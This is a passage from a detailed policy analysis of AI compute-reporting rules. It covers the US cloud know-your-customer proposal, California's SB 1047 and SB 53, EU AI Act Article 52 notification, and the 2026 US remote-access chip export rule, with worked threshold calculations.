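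Monitoring creates a similar incentive. If a provider ran a classifier only on its largest customers, most of the alarms might be correct, so each one could give the provider knowledge of a covered transaction. The provider could avoid this by not running the classifier, which many customers would also prefer.

The rule on wilful blindness is meant to prevent this. It would probably cover a salesperson who told a customer not to mention training, or a company that deleted the question about intended use from its order form just as the rule took effect. In both cases there is evidence that someone expected to learn a fact and avoided learning it.

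A provider that has never asked customers how they use its chips is harder to catch. It can point to a privacy policy adopted years earlier for commercial reasons, and to contracts that forbid it to inspect customers' work. The draft would not require it to ask, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of information that every provider must collect from a foreign customer includes the customer's owners, payment details and the location from which it will use the service. It omits intended use, which Egan and Heim had included in their list.

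The draft therefore sets a higher standard for identifying customers than for finding out what they are doing. A provider must verify a foreign customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, and must exercise "reasonable due diligence" when a customer claims to be American. The provider has no comparable duty to investigate a customer's model training.

A yearly description to Commerce would partly fill this gap. Each provider would have to describe its procedures for identifying foreign customers who train covered models, and the tools it uses to detect such training. A provider with no procedures would have to say so, and Commerce could then assess it and recommend improvements. But the draft sets no minimum standard for these procedures. Commerce could also excuse a provider from the identity checks and the yearly description if it has a good programme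 against abuse of its service, though the provider would still have to report training.

Commerce seems to have recognised the weakness. It asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. The draft uses "red flag" only for signs of malicious cyber activity, so a provider could find an order for 60,000 chips entirely free of red flags. (A later US rule on remote access to chips takes up the idea of presumed knowledge.)

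Providers would find it hardest to claim ignorance about their largest direct customers. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually specify the type of cluster and how the chips connect when they order, and that they negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team. A provider would have trouble persuading an investigator that nobody in those negotiations learned what the machines were for. The wilful-blindness rule is weakest when the provider sells through a reseller and may never meet the final user, or when a customer builds up capacity through many ordinary orders. These are also the cases where the provider has the least information.

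### Objections from commenters

Commerce received 522 submissions on the draft, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Many of the arguments concerned the definition of a large model, and commenters proposed alternatives.

Other law firms had also criticized the definition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that it could cover transactions involving every sufficiently large AI model, and Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* made the same complaint. The concern is well founded, because a general-purpose language model that can write a convincing email can help with social engineering, which is on Commerce's list of activities. The reference to cyberattacks therefore excludes few large language models, and the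 real limit would have come from the technical conditions that Commerce had yet to publish.

Wilson Sonsini also objected to the breadth of "IaaS". Commerce had included proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses, although customers use these for fixed tasks and do not run their own software on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had described the draft in its announcement as consistent with how industry and the public understand IaaS. The breadth is mostly harmless for training reports, since nobody can train a large model on a service that only translates web addresses. It matters more for the identity checks, which would apply to these companies regardless of how much compute they rent out.

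*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended going ahead with only the identity checks for now. CSET pointed out that Commerce would first have to determine whether a model had "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber use. This order was sensible, because a government that does not know who a provider's customers are gains little from a report that one of them may be training a model. But identity checks alone would not show Commerce which of thousands of verified customers had rented enough chips to matter. A size threshold like Egan and Heim's would have identified them without any judgement about capabilities.

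Cloud companies had made their main practical objections in the first round of comments, in 2021. Most commenters told Commerce that identity rules would be a burden, and some doubted that the rules would work, because skilled attackers can get around identity checks. Others warned that restrictions on foreign customers would send business to providers abroad. But Microsoft had publicly called for KYC checks on the users of powerful AI infrastructure before Order 14110 was issued.

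### The Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, objected to the proposal, citing the Stored Communications Act of 1986. This law forbids companies that offer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving customer records to a government body, unless an exception applies. It covers records about a customer as well as the contents of the customer's files. The government can usually use a subpoena to obtain basic records, such as a name, address and means of payment.

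Commerce's draft would have required providers to report much the same information routinely, without a subpoena or suspicion of a particular crime. A provider might then have to break either the reporting rule or the Act. An executive order cannot override an act of Congress, so the provider would need an exception in the Act, or another statute that allowed the disclosure.

Both executive orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president require reports about certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The one reply open to Commerce was to argue that this power extends to cloud customers. But the Stored Communications Act is later, deals specifically with customer records and contains no exception for emergency economic powers. The draft discusses European and Californian privacy law but never mentions the Stored Communications Act. An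 agency would normally answer such an objection when it published its final rule.

Customer consent could avoid much of the problem, because the Act allows disclosure when the customer agrees. Providers could write consent to reporting into their contracts, so a customer that refused would have to rent elsewhere. A foreign reseller could do the same with its own customers.

The objection is strongest when a provider reports just to be safe, because a provider that files a report the rule does not require cannot claim that the rule compelled it to disclose the records. If the awareness reading is correct, a company that reported all ten of the large customers in the earlier example would have disclosed some of their records without a legal duty to do so. The vague trigger therefore exposes the provider to liability for reporting too much as well as too little.

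### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, and it does not appear to have issued one since. Because a proposed rule is not binding, providers have had no duty to file training reports under it.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the training reports, along with that order's specific requirement that foreign resellers check their customers. Identity checks on direct foreign customers rest on Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself and which the revocation left in place. Commerce could still finalize that part of the draft.

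Commerce would have a harder time reviving the training reports under Order 13984. That order deals with identity checks, records and restrictions on foreign accounts used for cyberattacks, and it does not mention reports of AI training. The draft's formal list of legal authorities names Order 13984 and omits the revoked Order 14110, so a lawyer might argue that the reports never depended on Order 14110. But Commerce's own explanation traced the reporting duty to that order. A new version of the duty would probably need a new order or an act of Congress.

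## California's SB 1047 and the test of sufficient capacity

California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, would have required cloud companies to question any customer who used enough computing power to train such a model. The duty would not have depended on the provider knowing what the customer did with that power. Both houses passed the final text at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

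Most of the bill concerned developers, who would have had to write safety plans and hire auditors, but section 22604 set duties for the companies that run the computers. In the enrolled version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), those duties would have begun when a customer used resources that "would be sufficient to train a covered model". The meaning of that phrase depends on two definitions.

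SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines that could be used to train AI and that met the network and speed conditions in Order 14110's temporary test. The machines did not have to be in a single data center. The speed condition again meant about 50,500 H100s at the dense 8-bit peak, or half as many if "theoretical maximum" included the sparse speed.

This definition limited which operators had duties, but not which customers they had to consider. An operator with 60,000 linked chips would have had to apply the test to a customer who rented 1,000 of them. But an operator with 40,000 chips, counted at the dense speed, would have had no duties even if one customer rented them all for a year, which would have allowed about 5×10^26 operations at 40% utilisation.

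A "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model also produced a covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill's definition of a developer treated fine-tuning on this scale as a form of initial training, so a cautious operator would have used the lower figure.

### Duties to ask and keep records

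An operator needed written procedures for doing six things once a customer met the test:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- for a customer who repeatedly used this much compute, check the information and repeat the assessment before each use;
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with dates and times;
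- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

None of these duties required the operator to file routine reports. If a customer told the operator that it was about to train a covered model, the operator would have recorded this but would not have had to refuse the customer or notify anyone.

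In the earlier example of ten foreign customers with 60,000 chips each, Commerce would have received either ten reports or two, depending on the reading of its draft. California would have received none, but ten files would have been waiting with the operators. The Attorney General could have collected them by sending one request a year to each company with a large enough cluster. (The Stored Communications Act might have forced him to use a subpoena for some of the records. The bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted.)

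Under the awareness reading, the federal draft gave operators an incentive not to ask. SB 1047 would have removed much of that incentive, because operators would have had to ask, and a "yes" would have created no more work than a "no". A needless inquiry would also have done little harm, since a customer using 60,000 chips to simulate the weather would have answered some questions and heard nothing more.

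The bill's requirement to "assess" was weak because it set no standard for how thorough the assessment had to be. An operator could have accepted a one-line attestation that the chips were for inference, without checking its own power and network traffic readings. The bill also required the operator to identify the customer but, unlike Commerce's draft, did not explicitly require it to identify the customer's owners.

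The section had no clause on resellers either. If a reseller rented the 60,000 chips, the cloud company could have recorded "resale" as the business purpose. The reseller would have had to question its own customers only if it "operates" the cluster, a term the bill did not define.

Operators faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. For the $432 million contract in the example, the maximum first fine would have been about 0.01% of the contract's value, while the federal maximum was twice its value. California's small fines gave providers little reason to report or investigate customers just to be safe, but also little financial reason to be careful.

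### Sufficient over what period?

An operator could have applied this trigger without seeing the customer's workload. But the number of operations depends on time as well as chips, and the bill did not specify a period over which to count them. Even a small block of chips will reach 10^26 operations if the customer keeps it long enough.

The number of days comes from rearranging the formula for training compute:

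days = 10^26 ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak dense 16-bit throughput performs about 3.4×10^19 operations a day, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days.

| H100 chips rented | Days to 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Days to 10^26 at the full 8-bit peak | Days to 3×10^25 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,926 (eight years) | 585 | 878 |
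| 10,000 | 293 | 58 | 88 |
| 50,000 | 59 | 12 | 18 |

The bill did not settle which of these columns to use, because "would be sufficient" could refer to a realistic job or to the most the chips could do. A six-month contract for 10,000 chips falls well short of 10^26 in the second column but comes to three times that in the third.

The lack of a specified period causes more trouble than the lack of a specified utilisation rate. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips and renews every month. Each month's rental provides about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The customer never meets the test if the operator judges each rental separately, but meets it in the tenth month if the operator adds the months together.

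The clause on repeat customers required the operator to repeat its checks "prior to each utilization", which suggests that legislators meant to apply the test to each rental separately. This reading makes the test easier to apply but also easier to avoid, because a customer could split one long rental into short ones.

Counting all the compute a customer has ever used would prevent that, but it would eventually cover customers who could never have trained a frontier model in a useful amount of time. The customer with 1,000 chips would meet the test after eight years, probably long after replacing the chips. The operator would then have to collect the details required of a "prospective" customer from a company it had already served for eight years.

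A fixed time window would have solved most of this. In a July 2024 letter about the bill, Anthropic (2024) mentioned that frontier training runs may last several months, which suggests a window of about half a year. At 40% utilisation, a customer would need about 16,300 H100s to reach 10^26 in 180 days, 32,500 in 90 days, or 8,000 in a full year. The choice of window therefore changes the number of chips needed by a factor of four, and legislators left that choice to each operator.

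No time window would have addressed customers who rented from several companies, because each operator had to consider only the resources on its own machines. The bill did not require operators to share information with each other or ask what a customer rented elsewhere.

### The $100 million condition

The cost condition looks harder for an operator to apply, because it depends on how much the customer spends on one model. Under the bill, the developer would reasonably assess that cost using average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training.

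The operator only had to decide whether the resources would be sufficient to train a covered model. It could therefore have multiplied the chip-hours in the contract by a market price and compared the result with $100 million. This needs no estimate of utilisation, so in this respect the cost condition is easier to apply than the count of operations. An operator that ignored whatever the customer rented elsewhere could also have ruled out initial training of a covered model on any contract worth less than $100 million at market prices.

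In 2024 the $100 million condition would seldom have changed the result. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. A customer could perform them for $100 million only if the price fell from the $5 an hour assumed earlier to about $1.42, or to $2.85 for training in 8-bit at 40% of the higher peak.

The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. From that month, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would have risen only with inflation. As compute became cheaper, the trigger would have come to depend on the dollar amount. That would have been an improvement for operators, who know more about what a customer pays than about how many operations it runs.

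Operators would still have needed a price to apply the bill's cost condition. The bill named no price index, and cloud companies often charge less per hour for a year's commitment than for a single hour, so two operators could have valued the same contract differently. An earlier version would have helped by requiring operators to publish uniform price schedules. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that requirement as unrelated to catastrophic risk, and they did so in August. The change was reasonable, but it removed a public source of those prices.

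The fine-tuning route also had a cost condition, but it would hardly ever have mattered, because at 40% utilisation 3×10^25 operations cost more than $10 million at any price above about 47 cents per chip-hour. The operator's difficulty here was that the customer had to start from a covered model, and the operator could not see whether they had.

### Objections and amendments

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wanted checks on customers to keep malicious actors and foreign adversaries from misusing AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version. That version required operators to ask once a year whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the duty applied based on the capacity to train one. A customer could have truthfully answered no while training a model it planned to release later.

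The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes amendments that changed "deploy" to "train" and replaced the yearly check with one before each use. The amendments also removed the words "in the event of an emergency" from the requirement that operators be able to shut a customer down, and the final text did not specify who could order a shutdown or on what grounds. Cloud companies can already switch off their customers' machines, so they could have met this requirement with little effort. By the end of August, legislators had also added a privacy clause that let operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an employee's.

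Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Most of their objections recorded in the committees' analyses concerned developers, but one also applies to operators. A coalition led by the California Chamber argued that nobody could be certain what the 10^26 threshold meant in practice, and that it would be obsolete within a year.

This criticism was fair in March, when the definition also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An operator could not have judged that from a contract. The Senate committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity, and Wiener promised to work on it. By June the bill had dropped the benchmark test and added the $100 million condition, and the committee had proposed letting regulators update the number of operations from 2027.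 These changes made the threshold clearer and easier to keep current, but they did not add the missing period.

Anthropic made the most direct objection to section 22604. Its July letter asked legislators to delete the section because it duplicated existing federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety practices. The duplication claim was weak because Anthropic did not name the federal requirements, and the closest match, Commerce's January 2024 proposal, was still a draft. That proposal also applied only to foreign customers, while California's section covered all customers.

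The complaint about scope is stronger, since the rest of the bill covered how developers manage risk. But an operator's records would have given the state a way to find a developer who ignored the bill, which no duty on developers can do.

Legislators kept the section. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) listed it among the points legislators had not addressed, but thought the burdens would probably be manageable if the state enforced the bill judiciously. That seems right for companies that already keep billing records and access logs.

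In his veto, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size without considering how risky their uses were. This is a serious criticism of the duties on developers, who know what their models can do and where they will use them. It has less force against section 22604, because size is nearly all an operator can observe, and under the bill a large rental led only to questions.

### What SB 53 left out

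Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025, which places no duty on compute providers. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, lists the bill's subjects as foundation models, whistleblowers and CalCompute (a planned public computing cluster). SB 1047 had included all three.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which it described as governing AI systems built by frontier developers. This scope was close to what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. California now relies on developers to report on their own models. If a developer fails to do so, SB 53 does not require its cloud provider to have asked what the chips were for or recorded the answer.

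## Reporting by developers and cluster owners in the EU and the US

A developer that trains a model knows most of what its compute provider has to guess, including the job's purpose and how many chips the developer rented elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to report. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American developers and a separate one for companies that owned very large clusters.

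### Notification under the AI Act

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different kinds of task, and they belong to this class if their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to judge, especially before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. The developer of a model in this class must evaluate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

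Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The second event should nearly always come first. Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, notes that developers allocate compute before training starts, so they can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

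The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for this. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer should estimate the model's total training compute before it begins the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. A company that decided on 1 March to do a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training began in June. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking training compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training counts towards the same total.

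In the notification, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached it. A developer that thinks its model is not among the most advanced can argue this in the same notification, using evidence such as forecast benchmark scores. The developer carries the burden of proof and must keep meeting its other obligations while the Commission decides.

Like the American cloud proposal of January 2024, this duty depends on what the reporting company knows, but the test is much easier to apply to a developer, which will almost always know its own plans. The test is still somewhat vague, because the guidelines require early notification when a developer can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". A company that has budgeted for 9×10^24 FLOP, with an option to continue if the results are good, could dispute whether that phrase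 applies to it.

Cloud companies have no matching duty. Article 52 applies to the "provider", which the Act defines as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that only rents out the chips does not fit this definition, so it does not have to tell the Commission about its contracts, however large.

The company defined as the provider may not have the training logs. If one company pays another to develop a model and then releases it under its own name, the first company is the provider under the guidelines, even though the contractor ran the training. The provider has to get the number of operations from the contractor. This should be manageable, since it can write the figure into the contract, but a careless company could miss a two-week deadline because nobody told it that the training run had grown.

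The duty also applies only to models for the European market. It covers a Californian company that offers its model to Europeans over the internet, but not a company that trains a model in a European data center and sells it only in the United States. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. But a laboratory could train a very large model purely for its own research without having to notify anyone, even if it rented the computing power from a cloud company that knew about the contract.

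### Estimates, errors and default figures

Developers know more than cloud companies, but they don't know everything, and the Commission's guidelines deal with this fairly well.

A developer may estimate its compute by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, including the chip-based and parameter-based methods from the first section. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If it uses several kinds of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. It must write down its assumptions, which the Commission could check later.

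The 30% margin matters most for developers just under the threshold. A developer that estimates 9×10^24 FLOP could be using as much as 1.17×10^25. Only an estimate below about 7.7×10^24 keeps the whole range under the threshold. The guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate, not the top of the range, so the developer at 9×10^24 need not notify yet. It has to watch the total as training continues, which seems a sensible way to treat an honest estimate.

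A company that modifies another developer's model has a harder problem. It becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. But the original developer may never have published that figure. The modifier should then try to estimate it, perhaps from the number of parameters and tokens. If it cannot, the guidelines supply a default:

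- if the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP;
- if not, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. (The Commission uses 10^23 as its rough lower limit for a general-purpose model.)

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Using the dense 16-bit speed, that comes to

1,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0×10^24 FLOP.

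The same job on 5,000 chips would use 5.1×10^24 floating-point operations. Whether the company becomes a provider depends on which model it started from and what it knows about that model.

| Original model | Limit for the modifier | 1.0×10^24 job | 5.1×10^24 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk, known to have used 6.7×10^24 | 2.2×10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | Provider | Provider |
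| Systemic risk, known to have used 5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |

In both pairs of rows, the limit is lower for a company that doesn't know the original figure, because each default assumes the smallest original model that would normally belong to the class. The modifier therefore has a reason to ask the original developer for the figure or calculate it. The American cloud proposal, on the awareness reading, instead gave providers a reason to stay uninformed. The EU rules could occasionally do the same, since the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, and a company that modified such a model might be better off not knowing the figure.

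The modifier also has to know which of the two defaults applies. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would show which default applies for any model on it. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet.

The defaults do not solve a second difficulty, which is that earlier training counts towards the new model's total. In the first row of the table, the larger job would bring that total to about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the modified model would cross the threshold even though neither company's own training did. The modifier could work this out and notify only if it knew the original model's figure, and the guidelines offer no default for this calculation. If it cautiously assumed that the original had used just under 10^25 FLOP, nearly any modification large enough to make it a provider would put the new model over the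 threshold.

Few companies will face these problems for now, because few modifications are that large. The Commission accepts this and calls the one-third rule "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* likewise says that most fine-tuning will not subject companies to these obligations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could penalise developers for failing to do so. Developers who had trained, were training or were planning a model above the threshold that they would release later had two weeks from that date to notify. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells developers to file through EU SEND, a secure system for sending documents. According to a Commission FAQ, the AI Office (the part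 of the Commission that supervises these models) received information and held technical discussions with developers during that first year.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office first used its new powers to formally request information on 24 August. He describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

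Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's requests to 29 August and divides them into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security and outside testing. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal discussions. None of the requests that lawyers have described concerned an undeclared training run.

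The second group shows one way to find companies that don't comply. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, so anyone can see when a model on sale has no summary. Outsiders cannot see when a compute notification is missing, because the notifications are confidential. The published list of models with systemic risk would partly change this, since a competitor or researcher could point out a model that ought to be on it.

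The threshold may also change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that, according to an internal note, the Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, well above the ten or twenty that Erben and colleagues wanted such a threshold to capture.

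In May 2026, the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version.

An outdated threshold is less of a problem for a developer's report than it would be for a cloud company's, because a developer whose model is no longer near the frontier can say so when it notifies, and the Commission can release it from the extra duties. But reviewing each such argument takes the Commission time. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement.

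### The US proposal of September 2024

Executive Order 14110 had also told the Commerce Department to collect reports from American developers and from the owners of large clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter for national defense. The rule would have applied to American citizens, residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report every quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

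- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second for AI training, "without sparsity".

After a company notified the Bureau, the Bureau would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. For models, the questions would have covered security during training, who held the finished parameters and how those holders protected them, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

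The first trigger works much like the European one, because the developer plans the run and so knows roughly how large it will be. But the quarterly schedule is slower, so a company that decided on a run just after one filing date could have waited almost three months to report it. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days, so the company could have finished training before the government knew about the run. The European two-week deadline would have given the government more than a month's notice before the same run ended.

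The second trigger applies whether or not the cluster is used for training, so the owner has to report it even if it stands idle or only serves finished models. This makes the duty easy to apply, because the owner doesn't need to know how heavily the chips are used, what any job is for or who the customers are. It knows from its accounts how many chips it has bought, it can find their peak speed in the manufacturer's datasheet, and it designed or ordered the network that connects them.

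At the dense 8-bit speed, the threshold is again about 50,500 H100s. The words "without sparsity" specify which datasheet speed to use; the order's temporary test did not.

The trigger also avoids the question SB 1047 left open of how many months of rental to count. It depends on possessing a cluster that is fast enough, and a cluster's speed changes only when the owner adds or removes machines.

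Leases are the main complication. A laboratory that rents a whole cluster for five years and runs it with its own staff could be said to possess it, even though a cloud company owns the machines. A final rule would have needed to say which of them must report the cluster. Without that, both might report it, which would be a minor problem, or each might assume the other would, leaving the government with no record.

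A more basic limit is that a list of clusters records only what somebody could do with them. If the government had treated each entry as a likely training run, it would have suspected every company that runs a popular chatbot from a large data center. It could still have used the list as a quite accurate inventory of where the largest machines were and who controlled them.

Each of the two reports would have covered some runs that the other missed. A developer with 10,000 H100s would have been far below the cluster threshold, but it would have had to report a run that reached 10^26 operations, which would have taken 293 days at 40% utilisation. The rule did not cover a foreign company training from abroad on a rented American cluster. The cluster's owner would still have reported the machines, but not the customer, whose name Commerce's cloud proposal was meant to supply.

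The rule never took effect. The comment period ended in October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have revived the proposal since. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so the legal problem is smaller than for the cloud reports, though Congress must renew most of that Act periodically. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, also place duties on developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train.

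### If a developer stays silent

Asking developers to report produces much more accurate information than either reading of the American cloud proposal could have. In the earlier example, ten customers each rent 60,000 chips, and four of them train covered models. If the law requires developers to report and all four comply, the government receives four reports, each with an estimate from the company's own records, and the other six customers file nothing.

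If two of the four companies don't report, the government receives two reports and has no sign that any are missing. SB 1047 would at least have had the cloud companies keep files on all ten customers, whereas a rule that relies on developers alone requires no one else to keep records on the two that didn't report.

This matters less for the best-known developers, which will probably notify the Commission. They announce their models, compete on published tests and want European customers, so a missing notification would be hard to explain. Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can also demand its technical documentation, which must include the computing resources used in training. For these companies, the two-week rule mainly lets the Commission learn sooner what it would have learned anyway.

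The gap is wider for companies that the Commission has never dealt with, and during the months before a release. A small firm may cross the threshold after several rounds of fine-tuning without realising that the earlier training counts. Another may keep its model for internal use and decide, perhaps wrongly, that it has not placed the model on the market. A third may judge that nobody will find out. For a firm with little turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, while the 4,000-chip contract that can cross 10^25 costs about $43 million. A firm that thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught might treat the fine as a small addition to its costs.

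The Commission also has other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that it thinks poses systemic risks. All of these depend on someone knowing about the training and being willing to report it, so they could work well for a company with hundreds of employees or many business customers, but are less promising for a small team that has told nobody about its model.

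Cloud companies' billing records would be a more dependable check, but only on some kinds of false or missing report. They are of little use against a developer that slightly understates its compute. On the 4,000-chip contract, a developer could claim 29% utilisation instead of 33% and come out below the threshold, and the invoice would be consistent with either figure. The records are more useful for spotting a customer that has rented 60,000 chips for 60 days and notified nobody. Even at 10% utilisation, that customer has used about 3×10^25 operations, three times the European threshold, and if the work was training a model for the European market, it should have notified the Commission. Its cloud provider could point out the contract in a few minutes, but the Act does not require it to.

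## The US remote access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the United States began to control some AI chips according to who rents them. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it provides more than a set amount of capacity to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The data center may also need a licence to keep renting out its advanced chips. A supplier that cannot find out who the data center's customers are must normally assume, before it ships, that the data center is over that limit.

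The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this through an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applied from its publication on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. It is mainly a licensing rule, but two of its exclusions depend on reports to the government. (Its text refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI, following an executive order.)

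### From buying chips to renting them

For years BIS did not treat renting out a computer as an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

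BIS meanwhile tightened the rules on buying chips. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The 2023 rule covered chips "for" such a company but did not expressly mention renting. As a result, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026), companies built data centers in South-East Asia to sell computing time to customers in China, who could not lawfully buy the same chips.

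In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes it. BIS guidance from May 2025 advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. At 700 watts a chip, 10 megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s, or fewer after allowing for cooling and networking.

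BIS also began to make customer screening a licensing condition. A 15 January rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) required the recipient to check its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule applies a similar idea to data centers worldwide.

### Who needs a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

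- it is exporting advanced AI chips or servers that contain them, moving them from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country;
- they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", a measure of the combined speed of a group of chips;
- this access goes "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran;
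- the company has "knowledge" of this, which includes awareness of a high probability, as in the 2024 cloud proposal.

Below, "restricted companies" means companies that are in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence, which lets the government act on its own intelligence without first proving what the supplier knew.

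The test applies to the data center as a whole. If a data center in Norway rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and orders another 100 for a Norwegian university, the rule on its face requires a licence for the university's chips too, because they are going to a data center above the threshold. This may be why Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest.

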